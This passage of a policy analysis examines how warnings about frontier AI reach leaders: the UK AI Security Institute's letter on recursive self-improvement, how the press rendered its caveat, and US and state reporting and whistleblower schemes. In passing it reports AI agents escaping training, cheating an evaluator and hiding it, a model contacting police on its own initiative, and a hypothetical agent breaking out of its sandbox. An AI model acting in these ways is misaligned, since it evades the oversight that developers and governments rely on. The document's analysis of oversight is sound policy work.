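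The institute's main weakness is that it depends on companies agreeing to share their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British testers. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A prime minister who relies on the institute for warnings therefore depends on the company with the most dangerous model choosing to cooperate.

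### The chief scientific adviser's smaller part

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser took scientific warnings to the prime minister. On AI this has mostly fallen to the institute, although the adviser's office, the Government Office for Science, was involved at the start. For the Bletchley summit, the science department published *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper on what AI models could do and might soon do. The Government Office for Science wrote a companion paper on longer-term risks. It described five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappointed. It also said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from a badly controlled future system, though many experts thought this very unlikely.

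This careful work gave ministers a range of possibilities, while the 2026 letter gave them a direction. But the office could only compile what others knew, and once the institute could test models itself, ministers had less reason to ask anyone else. By November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office attributed Burnham's view of the danger to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI laboratories, and did not mention the chief scientific adviser.

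The institute probably knows more about frontier models than anyone else in government, so it makes sense for it to brief the prime minister. But nobody outside the institute has an obvious duty to check its judgment. During the pandemic, Vallance had a large group of outside scientists to argue with before he spoke to Johnson. The chief scientific adviser also works outside the science department, which has to both promote and examine the AI industry, so the adviser could give a prime minister an independent second opinion.

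### What Burnham had already heard

The AI developer Anthropic had issued a public warning before Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 5 June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted all AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

The subject became hard for politicians to avoid in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 175 million views by the end of the month (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. When MPs questioned Burnham,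 he acknowledged "risks to national security". He then told the UN General Assembly that the frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk", and offered Britain as an honest broker between rival countries.

His AI minister was less worried. Kanishka Narayan told Fortune at the Labour Party conference that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that he took the researchers' fears seriously. But he was much more concerned about hacking and biochemical weapons, and thought the reasoning needed to make runaway models an existential danger was "quite significant and severe". He also saw no need for a new law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him saying that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power stations and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. A lawyer told her he was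 overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but generally commits no crime.

Burnham therefore had two views available within his own government. If he had relied on the minister responsible, he would have heard that loss of control was a lesser worry. In the letter, people who test the models gave him a different emphasis.

### What the letter told him

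Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed them on what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace, and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. The letter, signed by de Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, is dated 29 November.

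Self (2026), in *Burnham*, an article for Politics.co.uk, quotes the letter at length. Its argument goes roughly as follows.

1. AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models", and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
2. Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and "there is no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
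3. If capabilities keep accelerating and safety techniques do not, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain".
4. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way".

Some of the evidence came from the institute's own hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length grows nearly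 threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

These figures are good evidence that models are improving faster at hacking. They are weaker evidence for the first step in the argument, that AI is speeding up its own development, because models could also be improving faster for other reasons, such as more computing power. The main public evidence on that question came from METR, the independent evaluation group, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. With "substantial uncertainty", it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If so, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help, instead of two. This is a big effect, but people were still choosing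 the research and running the company.

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published twelve days before the letter, gives reasons to distrust such estimates. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report, and it redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and the prospect of machines that improve themselves attracts investors. The institute is not selling shares, so its agreement with the companies' account is some evidence for it. But much of what the institute knows about the companies' research comes from the companies, so a prime minister who hears the same thing from Amodei on Saturday and de Zoete on Sunday should not count it as two independent findings.

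The fourth step is the most important for a head of government, and the hardest to handle. Like the UN panel's "evidence dilemma", it is a reason to prepare before there is proof. But if clear evidence may come only afterwards, its absence can never reassure anybody, and a prime minister cannot tell when the danger has receded. The remedy is to name the early signs that would make the testers more or less worried, such as the share of a laboratory's experiments that AI designs, and require companies to report them.

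The letter's central sentence also has the weakness that Sherman Kent complained about in 1951. "Highly uncertain" and "could" together allow almost any probability. One reader might take them to mean one chance in twenty and another an even chance. "Significant consequences for harm" is just as vague. The letter's main conclusion gave Burnham neither a clear statement of the stakes, as Southwood gave ministers, nor a probability, as officials gave Johnson. The directors may have judged, perhaps rightly, that any number would be false precision, but a rough range with an explanation of its weakness would have told him more.

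### What happened to "highly uncertain"

On Monday afternoon Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he read out the institute's conclusion in full, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". The caveat had clearly reached him. In 1989, by contrast, Baroness Trumpington did not repeat the words "extremely serious" to Parliament.

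The caveat had a harder time elsewhere.

| Where | How it expressed the institute's doubt |
|---|---|
| The letter | "though remain highly uncertain" |
| Burnham, reading to the committee | The same words |
| Reuters and Politics.co.uk | Quoted in full |
| Associated Press | "though is not certain" |
| Prime Minister's Office, press notice | No mention of the institute's uncertainty, but "it looks like we could be approaching" |
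| Press Association and PoliticsHome, headlines and summaries | Only "could" |

The Associated Press story on ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), made the smallest and perhaps the most misleading change. "Not certain" can describe someone who is 95 percent sure, while "highly uncertain" can describe someone who is only 50 percent sure.

Headlines have little room for caveats, but "could" at least preserves some doubt. Lynch and Corbett (2026) fairly reported in the opening of *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that expert advice "suggested" AI could advance faster than people can control it. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) first appeared 26 minutes before the government put the letter online. Four days later, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines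 Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) summarised the warning in almost the same terms but attributed it to Burnham alone. This presented the testers' uncertain judgment as the prime minister's opinion, which his opponents could treat as a political position.

The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten exaggerated the institute's message. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reported that a new breakthrough had accelerated AI and that the people behind it risked losing control. Its headline described the letter's writers as the people who know most about AI safety in the world. The institute had described a trend, and a reader would reasonably respond more urgently to a breakthrough.

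The strongest phrase of the day, "tipping point", was Burnham's and not the institute's, and it was the one that spread. His prepared statement described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and he told the committee, "We're at the tipping point". He also told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. A prime minister has to persuade other governments as well as describe the evidence, and the words "highly uncertain" would not persuade the G20 to act.

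Anyone could check what the letter said because Burnham had asked the institute to publish it. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) appeared on the government's website at 15:24, ten minutes after the press notice. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) also announced it on the institute's own site, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Publication had not protected the Southwood report's caveat, but this letter was only four pages long, and reporters could copy its main judgment in one sentence.

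### The attack on the pensions department

In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham raised it at the Liaison Committee alongside the institute's warning, and many reports treated the two as one story.

His office said that investigations were continuing and that the "speed and nature" of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. The Associated Press wrote that Burnham had disclosed that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", and Woollacott called it "AI-fuelled", so this caveat was lost sooner than the one in the letter. Nobody had yet established who was behind the attack. Its speed was a reasonable basis for suspecting AI, which lets an attacker do in minutes what used to take days, but a well-prepared human team can also move quickly.

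Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The figure came from reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's defensive cyber agency. Attacks were very probably increasing, given what the institute had measured, but the count also depends on victims recognising the use of AI, and they were more likely to look for it in November than in June.

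The attack made the letter easier to believe, but it was evidence of a different danger. Somebody apparently used AI to break into a government department, whereas de Zoete and Burnikell were mainly worried about systems that people can no longer oversee. Better defences would help prevent break-ins but do little to keep AI systems under human oversight. Ministers who hear about both dangers in one afternoon may feel that a review of passwords and firewalls is a sufficient response to the letter.

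It is hard to say how much the attack influenced Burnham. He had been talking about AI risk since September, and had already promised to make it the centrepiece of Britain's year leading the G20. Those speeches suggest that he would have taken the letter seriously anyway. The attack more plausibly explains the cyber measures. It also gave him an example that voters could understand, and gave pensioners who could not reach a website a reason to listen when he talked about AI that week.

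### What the government did

The announcements of 30 November look like a large response to a one-day-old letter. Several of them were older.

| Measure | New on 30 November? |
|---|---|
| AI cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | Yes |
| Four guardrails for an international agreement | Yes, as a list |
| Details of new international standards from the institute, before the G20 meeting in Miami | Yes |
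| Reviews of the pensions attack and of every department's cyber defences | Yes, in response to the attack |
| AI at the centre of the G20 presidency in 2027 | No, promised at the Labour conference |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | No, in the Budget |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No, though the government promised an amendment |

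The £500 million is in addition to £200 million from the last spending review. The government did not say how much of the £500 million would go to the institute, and hospitals alone could use most of it.

The cabinet committee may matter most in the long run. Its ministers can take decisions on behalf of the whole government, so warnings about AI can now be sent to a group with the power to act on them. Burnham will chair it himself, whereas Trump left the chair of his Super Intelligence Force to an official. But the British committee is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage it safely, so its duties are divided, as the agriculture ministry's once were. The announcement named no other members, and it did not give the institute or the chief scientific adviser a seat or the right to put items on the agenda.

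Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on his four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

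The first guardrail is the most difficult, because it requires something the institute said there was no reliable evidence anyone could do with more capable systems. Somebody still has to find a method. The others are more practical, particularly incident reporting, although an incident report would not reveal a fivefold speedup in a company's research if nothing went wrong. None of the four would slow recursive self-improvement or set a point at which companies must stop. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it asked the industry to prepare for a slowdown, and The Straits Times has since reported a plan by Amodei to put a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

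The guardrails are also milder than the mandatory pre-release tests that leaders of 20 countries, not including Britain, had called for in September. Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. That offer would not have obtained the model that Anthropic reportedly withheld. He did not announce an AI bill.

The timetable also fits badly with the warning. Burnham will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the institute's doubling time of under five months holds until then, models will be able to do cyber tasks more than five times as long as they can today. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and the institute's standards are due in time for the American-hosted G20 meeting in December 2026.

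### How long the warning took

Counting only from the letter, this is one of the fastest responses on record. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote on Sunday, and Burnham announced the cabinet committee the next day.

This almost certainly gives the letter too much credit. Burnham's office said that he had talked to the institute "over recent days", so he had heard at least some of it before Sunday. The institute's chief technology officer also advises him, so it did not need a letter to reach him. The letter came one day after the calls to Amodei and Hassabis and one day before a session the committee had already arranged. These dates suggest that the institute may also have been putting what Burnham already knew on record for Parliament and the public.

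It is just as hard to establish when the specialists knew. The institute's tests showed the faster doubling by February, nine to ten months before the letter. Anthropic's public warning came 177 days before the letter, and METR's assessment came 24 days before it. Burnham was not yet prime minister at the time of the first two. He probably understood the essentials by his UN speech in late September. If so, the news reached him within about three months of his taking office, and his government took another nine or ten weeks to set up a committee. Most of the delay would then have been in the government's response.

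A minister or prime minister can hear private briefings for months without acting, and nobody outside government will know. Once Burnham had read the signed letter to MPs, he needed something to announce. Sachs had much the same effect on Roosevelt privately, when he went back to see him over breakfast.

### Reactions at home and abroad

Most of the substantial criticism of British policy came before the letter. Breese wrote that the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety but had not decided which risks to address. Ministers were under pressure to prevent a future catastrophe, while AI was already causing harm, including a false intelligence report that could have led to an armed clash. The letter helped campaigners who were worried about a future catastrophe, but it did not settle the argument over which risks to address, because the institute had not compared loss of control with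 other dangers. The £500 million spread over testing, hospitals and councils suggests that ministers had not chosen between the risks either.

The strongest resistance came from Washington. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's claim in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump had also called talk of AI risks a hoax, and according to Ahmed, the White House had reportedly told G20 members to stay away from new global rules. A compact without the United States would exclude the country where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their models.

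Burnham has offered to open the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help governments that have no testers of their own, and Trump's advisers would find it harder to dismiss a finding as a British opinion if several governments had checked it. The institute has already worked this way with its American counterpart, CAISSI, on Kimi K3. But if CAISSI's staff reached the same conclusion about recursive self-improvement, they would have to report it to the White House informally, and they have no head of government who would read it out.

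## Proposed channels for frontier AI warnings

Several American organisations have proposed channels that would let the US testing centre warn the president as directly as the British institute warned Burnham. By early December 2026 the government had not adopted any of them in full. All the proposals rely on the centre, which they call by its old name, CAISI, and differ mainly over whom its director should tell.

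### A testing centre that can call the president

The most direct line appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo by one of the group's policy fellows. The fellow wants Congress to build CAISI into a much larger centre, CAISI+, and to make its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. A warning would travel like this:

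1. The centre's staff find a danger while testing a model, or a company alerts them under an agreement for emergencies.
2. The director tells the national security adviser, without going through the commerce secretary.
3. If the danger is imminent or critical, the director puts an assessment into the President's Daily Brief. The director can also call an emergency meeting of the council's Cabinet-level committee.

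The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The total over the proposed first authorisation of five years would be $490 million to $1.05 billion. The plan includes a computing facility that could withstand foreign intelligence services, so that the centre could safely hold a copy of a company's model. The fellow allowed at least 18 months for the centre to reach full capacity, so if Congress approved it today, it would not be ready before mid-2028.

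The president could still fire the director at will. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days in April 2026, and a higher title alone would not have protected him. Direct access also doesn't guarantee that a president will act. Robert O'Brien had it in January 2020, but seven weeks passed between his warning to Trump and the advice to Americans to avoid contact. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham is a more encouraging precedent, although the institute's chief technology officer was already advising him.

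### A hub in the intelligence director's office

*After Mythos*, which Rosen and Covino wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes instead that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combine everything the government knows about AI risk. They made the proposal while the White House was still weighing its response to Anthropic's model.

CAISI would supply companies' risk reports and the results of outside tests, and the intelligence agencies would add their secret findings on foreign models and hackers. The director's office would send the combined information to the agencies that defend networks, to other departments' chief AI officers and to industry. If an incident exceeded an agreed severity, the government would convene a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats, drawing on a reserve of outside experts who already had security clearance.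 Rosen and Covino also want officials to agree on warning signs in advance and tie each to a response, such as tighter export controls.

They put CAISI's share of the cost at $84 million a year or more, but gave no price for the hub or the reserve.

A hub is well suited to preventing a failure like Pearl Harbor, where several agencies held parts of the evidence. It would have helped less in 1990, when analysts across the government shared the same wrong assumption about Iraq. Another weakness is that Rosen and Covino describe in detail how information would reach the agencies, but not how it would reach the president. The president's daily briefing could include an AI finding, but someone would have to decide to put it there.

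Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force has put part of this design in place. The missing part is a stronger CAISI, with its own statute and the right to test models that companies use only internally. Rosen and Covino point out that the existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies mean to release, which may leave out the most capable ones.

### A standing group with plans prepared in advance

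*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, focuses more on what officials would do after a warning than on how it would reach them. Making a federal rule typically takes two to three years. In the 180 days that Trump's staff took to write the AI Action Plan, the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled.

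Under the plan proposed by Egan and colleagues, CAISI would lead on AI risk across the government and pass its findings to a standing working group run jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would report to Congress every quarter and keep a playbook for each kind of danger, listing the legal powers available and the people who must be told. Egan and colleagues modelled the working group on the Cyber Response Group, which has met regularly since 2016, not only in emergencies. They cite the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that agencies had held the necessary intelligence but kept it in separate compartments.

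Under this proposal, CAISI would receive $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. It is the cheapest of the proposals with cost estimates, but still costs almost three times the $20 million that House spending rules allow.

The playbooks are the best idea in the plan. A playbook might have better prepared the British government for the news about beef in March 1996. The working group is less promising, since one of its two leaders would be the director of an office that Trump left without a head for nearly two years in his first term. The escalation rules would keep "key decision makers" informed, but that may not include the president.

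Egan and colleagues also want a permanent board to investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand documents. Its forerunner, the Cyber Safety Review Board, finished only three major investigations before Trump dismissed its members in early 2025. Those members were part-time, and the board could not compel companies to cooperate. It took almost a year to report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft in 2023, but it publicly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. The proposed board would help the government learn from an escape, but it could not warn a president while one was happening.

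### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It proposes that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet member, which would remove one layer between the testers and the president. Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

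OpenAI also wants outside auditors to check the largest developers every year. Assessors certified by CAISI would measure how far companies had got towards recursive self-improvement and report their findings to CAISI. This would give a government some of the early signs that the British letter lacked. OpenAI gave no cost for any of this.

The blueprint's weak point is its incident rule, which would require companies to report only incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that escaped from OpenAI that summer were in training and tests, so the rule might not have required the company to report its best-known incident. A federal law based on the blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, including California's, which covers internal models. OpenAI wrote the blueprint before the escapes became public, and it did disclose them, but the rule also has to work for companies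 that would rather not disclose incidents.

### Plans in Britain

Burnham already has a direct line to his testers, so the British debate is more about how the government should use it. *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, covers how his government can handle the risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published on 12 October 2026, ministers are considering how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

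The Cabinet Office gave no cost or deadline for these measures. They would probably be introduced through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A duty in that bill might therefore apply to the victims of a runaway agent but not to the laboratory that lost control of it. Still, the slow reporting of the first mad cow cases is a good reason to collect reports of near-misses widely.

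### Laws that make companies report

All of these designs depend on companies telling the government what has gone wrong, but companies can suffer for being honest. Egan and colleagues recall that Anthropic was criticized for disclosing that one of its models, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Other companies' models were found to do the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

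No federal law requires an AI laboratory to report a model's escape. Three states have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, but only California's is in force. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
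| New York, RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reporting | Starts in 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for staff who report AI dangers | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| British reporting of incidents and near-misses | Undecided | Under consideration |
| Outside reviews of companies' risk reports | Nothing | Voluntary |

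In California, a company reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the report to include only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. The office must review each report, but the law sets no deadline. The office or the attorney general "may" pass the report to the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. From 2027 the legislature and the governor will get an annual summary without names.

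New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will report to a new state office. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. Companies' reports will stay out of public records, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Private parties cannot sue under the law, so only the state can enforce it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

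The definitions in California's law matter more than its deadlines, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that companies must report require actual harm. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it leads to injury or loss of property. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving the company to get around its controls. This counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

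Under these definitions, the 20 visa applications and the false homicide tip of 2026 were probably not reportable. The escape at OpenAI might have been, because the company's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, though a lawyer could argue that the company did not have to report it because of the tests or the degree of risk.

California can also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The breach protocol that Emil Michael is preparing for the Super Intelligence Force could therefore replace the state's rules for companies that choose it.

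### Protection for staff who raise alarms

If a company decides that an event is not reportable, the warning may depend on an employee who disagrees. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's law would protect staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee may tell the authorities about a breach of the law, such as a missing incident report or a misleading public statement. Only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law.

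The boundaries of the smaller group are uncertain. A court might include everyone in information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Outside evaluators and contractors have no protection, although laboratories often use contractors to attack their models in tests. A warning about an incident that might kill 49 people would fall below the threshold. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, although a dismissed employee can also sue for damages.

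Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and report to their board every quarter. This is the most useful part of the law, because a board, unlike the state's emergency office, can stop a project. The attorney general, who receives complaints from staff, has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken.

Egan and colleagues want Congress to pass the federal whistleblower bill, which would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security. As of 1 November 2025, the bill, sponsored by Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte, had not moved past committee. Legal protection might have let Jacob Coxon warn officials without resigning from Anthropic, but a confidential complaint would hardly have had the same effect as his public post.

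### Outside checks on companies' risk reports

A company's risk report can also mislead a government without containing anything false. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims nobody gave them. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

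METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

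The two organisations agreed that the risk was low, and a summary for a busy president would probably record only that. But the risk may stay low if the reason is that the safeguards work, whereas a judgement based on the models' limited abilities expires as they improve, and the president needs to be briefed again on the next model. The Southwood report called the risk it assessed "remote", and nobody set a date after which that judgement would no longer hold.

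Such a review costs the government nothing and is public, so it could correct a company's account even if officials preferred not to. But it depends on the company's consent. The Institute for Law & AI does not list an outside audit among the main requirements of California's law, and nobody has the job of taking METR's findings to a head of government.

### A Friday night escape

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on Friday 11 December 2026 an AI agent in a California laboratory escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server. Nobody is hurt. An engineer notices at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and the company confirms what happened by 6 a.m. Both times are optimistic, since Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had contacted the Philadelphia police.

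The table shows how the news would travel along three routes, with times in hours from the escape. One route is California's law, the only state reporting law in force that night. The other two are the Federation of American Scientists' enlarged centre and Rosen and Covino's hub, both of which are assumed to exist already.

| Step | California law | Enlarged centre | Intelligence hub |
|---|---|---|---|
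| Company confirms the escape | Hour 8 (assumption) | Hour 8 (assumption) | Hour 8 (assumption) |
| Government first hears | Hour 368 (legal deadline) | Hour 9 (assumption) | Hour 9 (assumption) |
| First assessment is ready | Hour 440 (assumption) | Hour 21 (assumption) | Hour 21 (assumption) |
| Intelligence director's office adds secret information | No such step | No such step | Hour 27 (assumption) |
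| Outside experts report | No such step | No such step | Hour 51 (assumption) |
| President hears | Hour 488 (assumption) | Hour 24 (assumption) | Hour 58 (assumption) |

On the California route, the warning could stall on Saturday morning. The company's lawyers may decide that an escape without injuries is not a critical safety incident, in which case the 15-day reporting period never begins. An engineer who disagrees can go to the attorney general, but a contractor who does so risks losing the work. If the lawyers decide to report, the company has until 6 a.m. on Sunday 27 December. The table then allows three days for the emergency office to review the report and two more for it to reach the White House through a federal agency. The president would hear at 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, but only if the state and the agency each chose to pass the report on.

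If the agent had got into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, the law would give the company 24 hours, until 6 a.m. on Sunday, to report it, and telling a local police force could be enough. From January, New York's 72-hour limit would set a deadline of 6 a.m. on Tuesday (hour 80) for a covered incident, but the state defines loss of control in much the same way, so the lawyers would face the same question.

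With the enlarged centre, the company calls at 7 a.m. on Saturday and the testers spend 12 hours on its records. The director reaches the national security adviser at 8 p.m., and the adviser phones the president at 10 p.m. The warning could stall with the director, who has to judge whether a break-in that hurt nobody is "imminent or critical", or with the adviser, who might decide it can wait until Monday.

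The hub uses the same 12-hour assessment, then spends six hours checking it against secret intelligence and gives outside experts a day to study it. The president hears the warning at the 8 a.m. briefing on Monday. It could stall if the incident falls just below the threshold for convening the expert council, or if the experts are hard to find on a Sunday. The warning arrives 34 hours later than the phone call, but by then officials may know whether a foreign government was involved in the escape and whether other laboratories' models could also escape.

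The company's call at hour 9 matters far more than the choice between these two designs. The call is voluntary under both, as it is under the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October. If the company waited for California's deadline before telling anyone, the president would hear from the enlarged centre at hour 383 or from the hub at hour 417, both more than two weeks after the escape.
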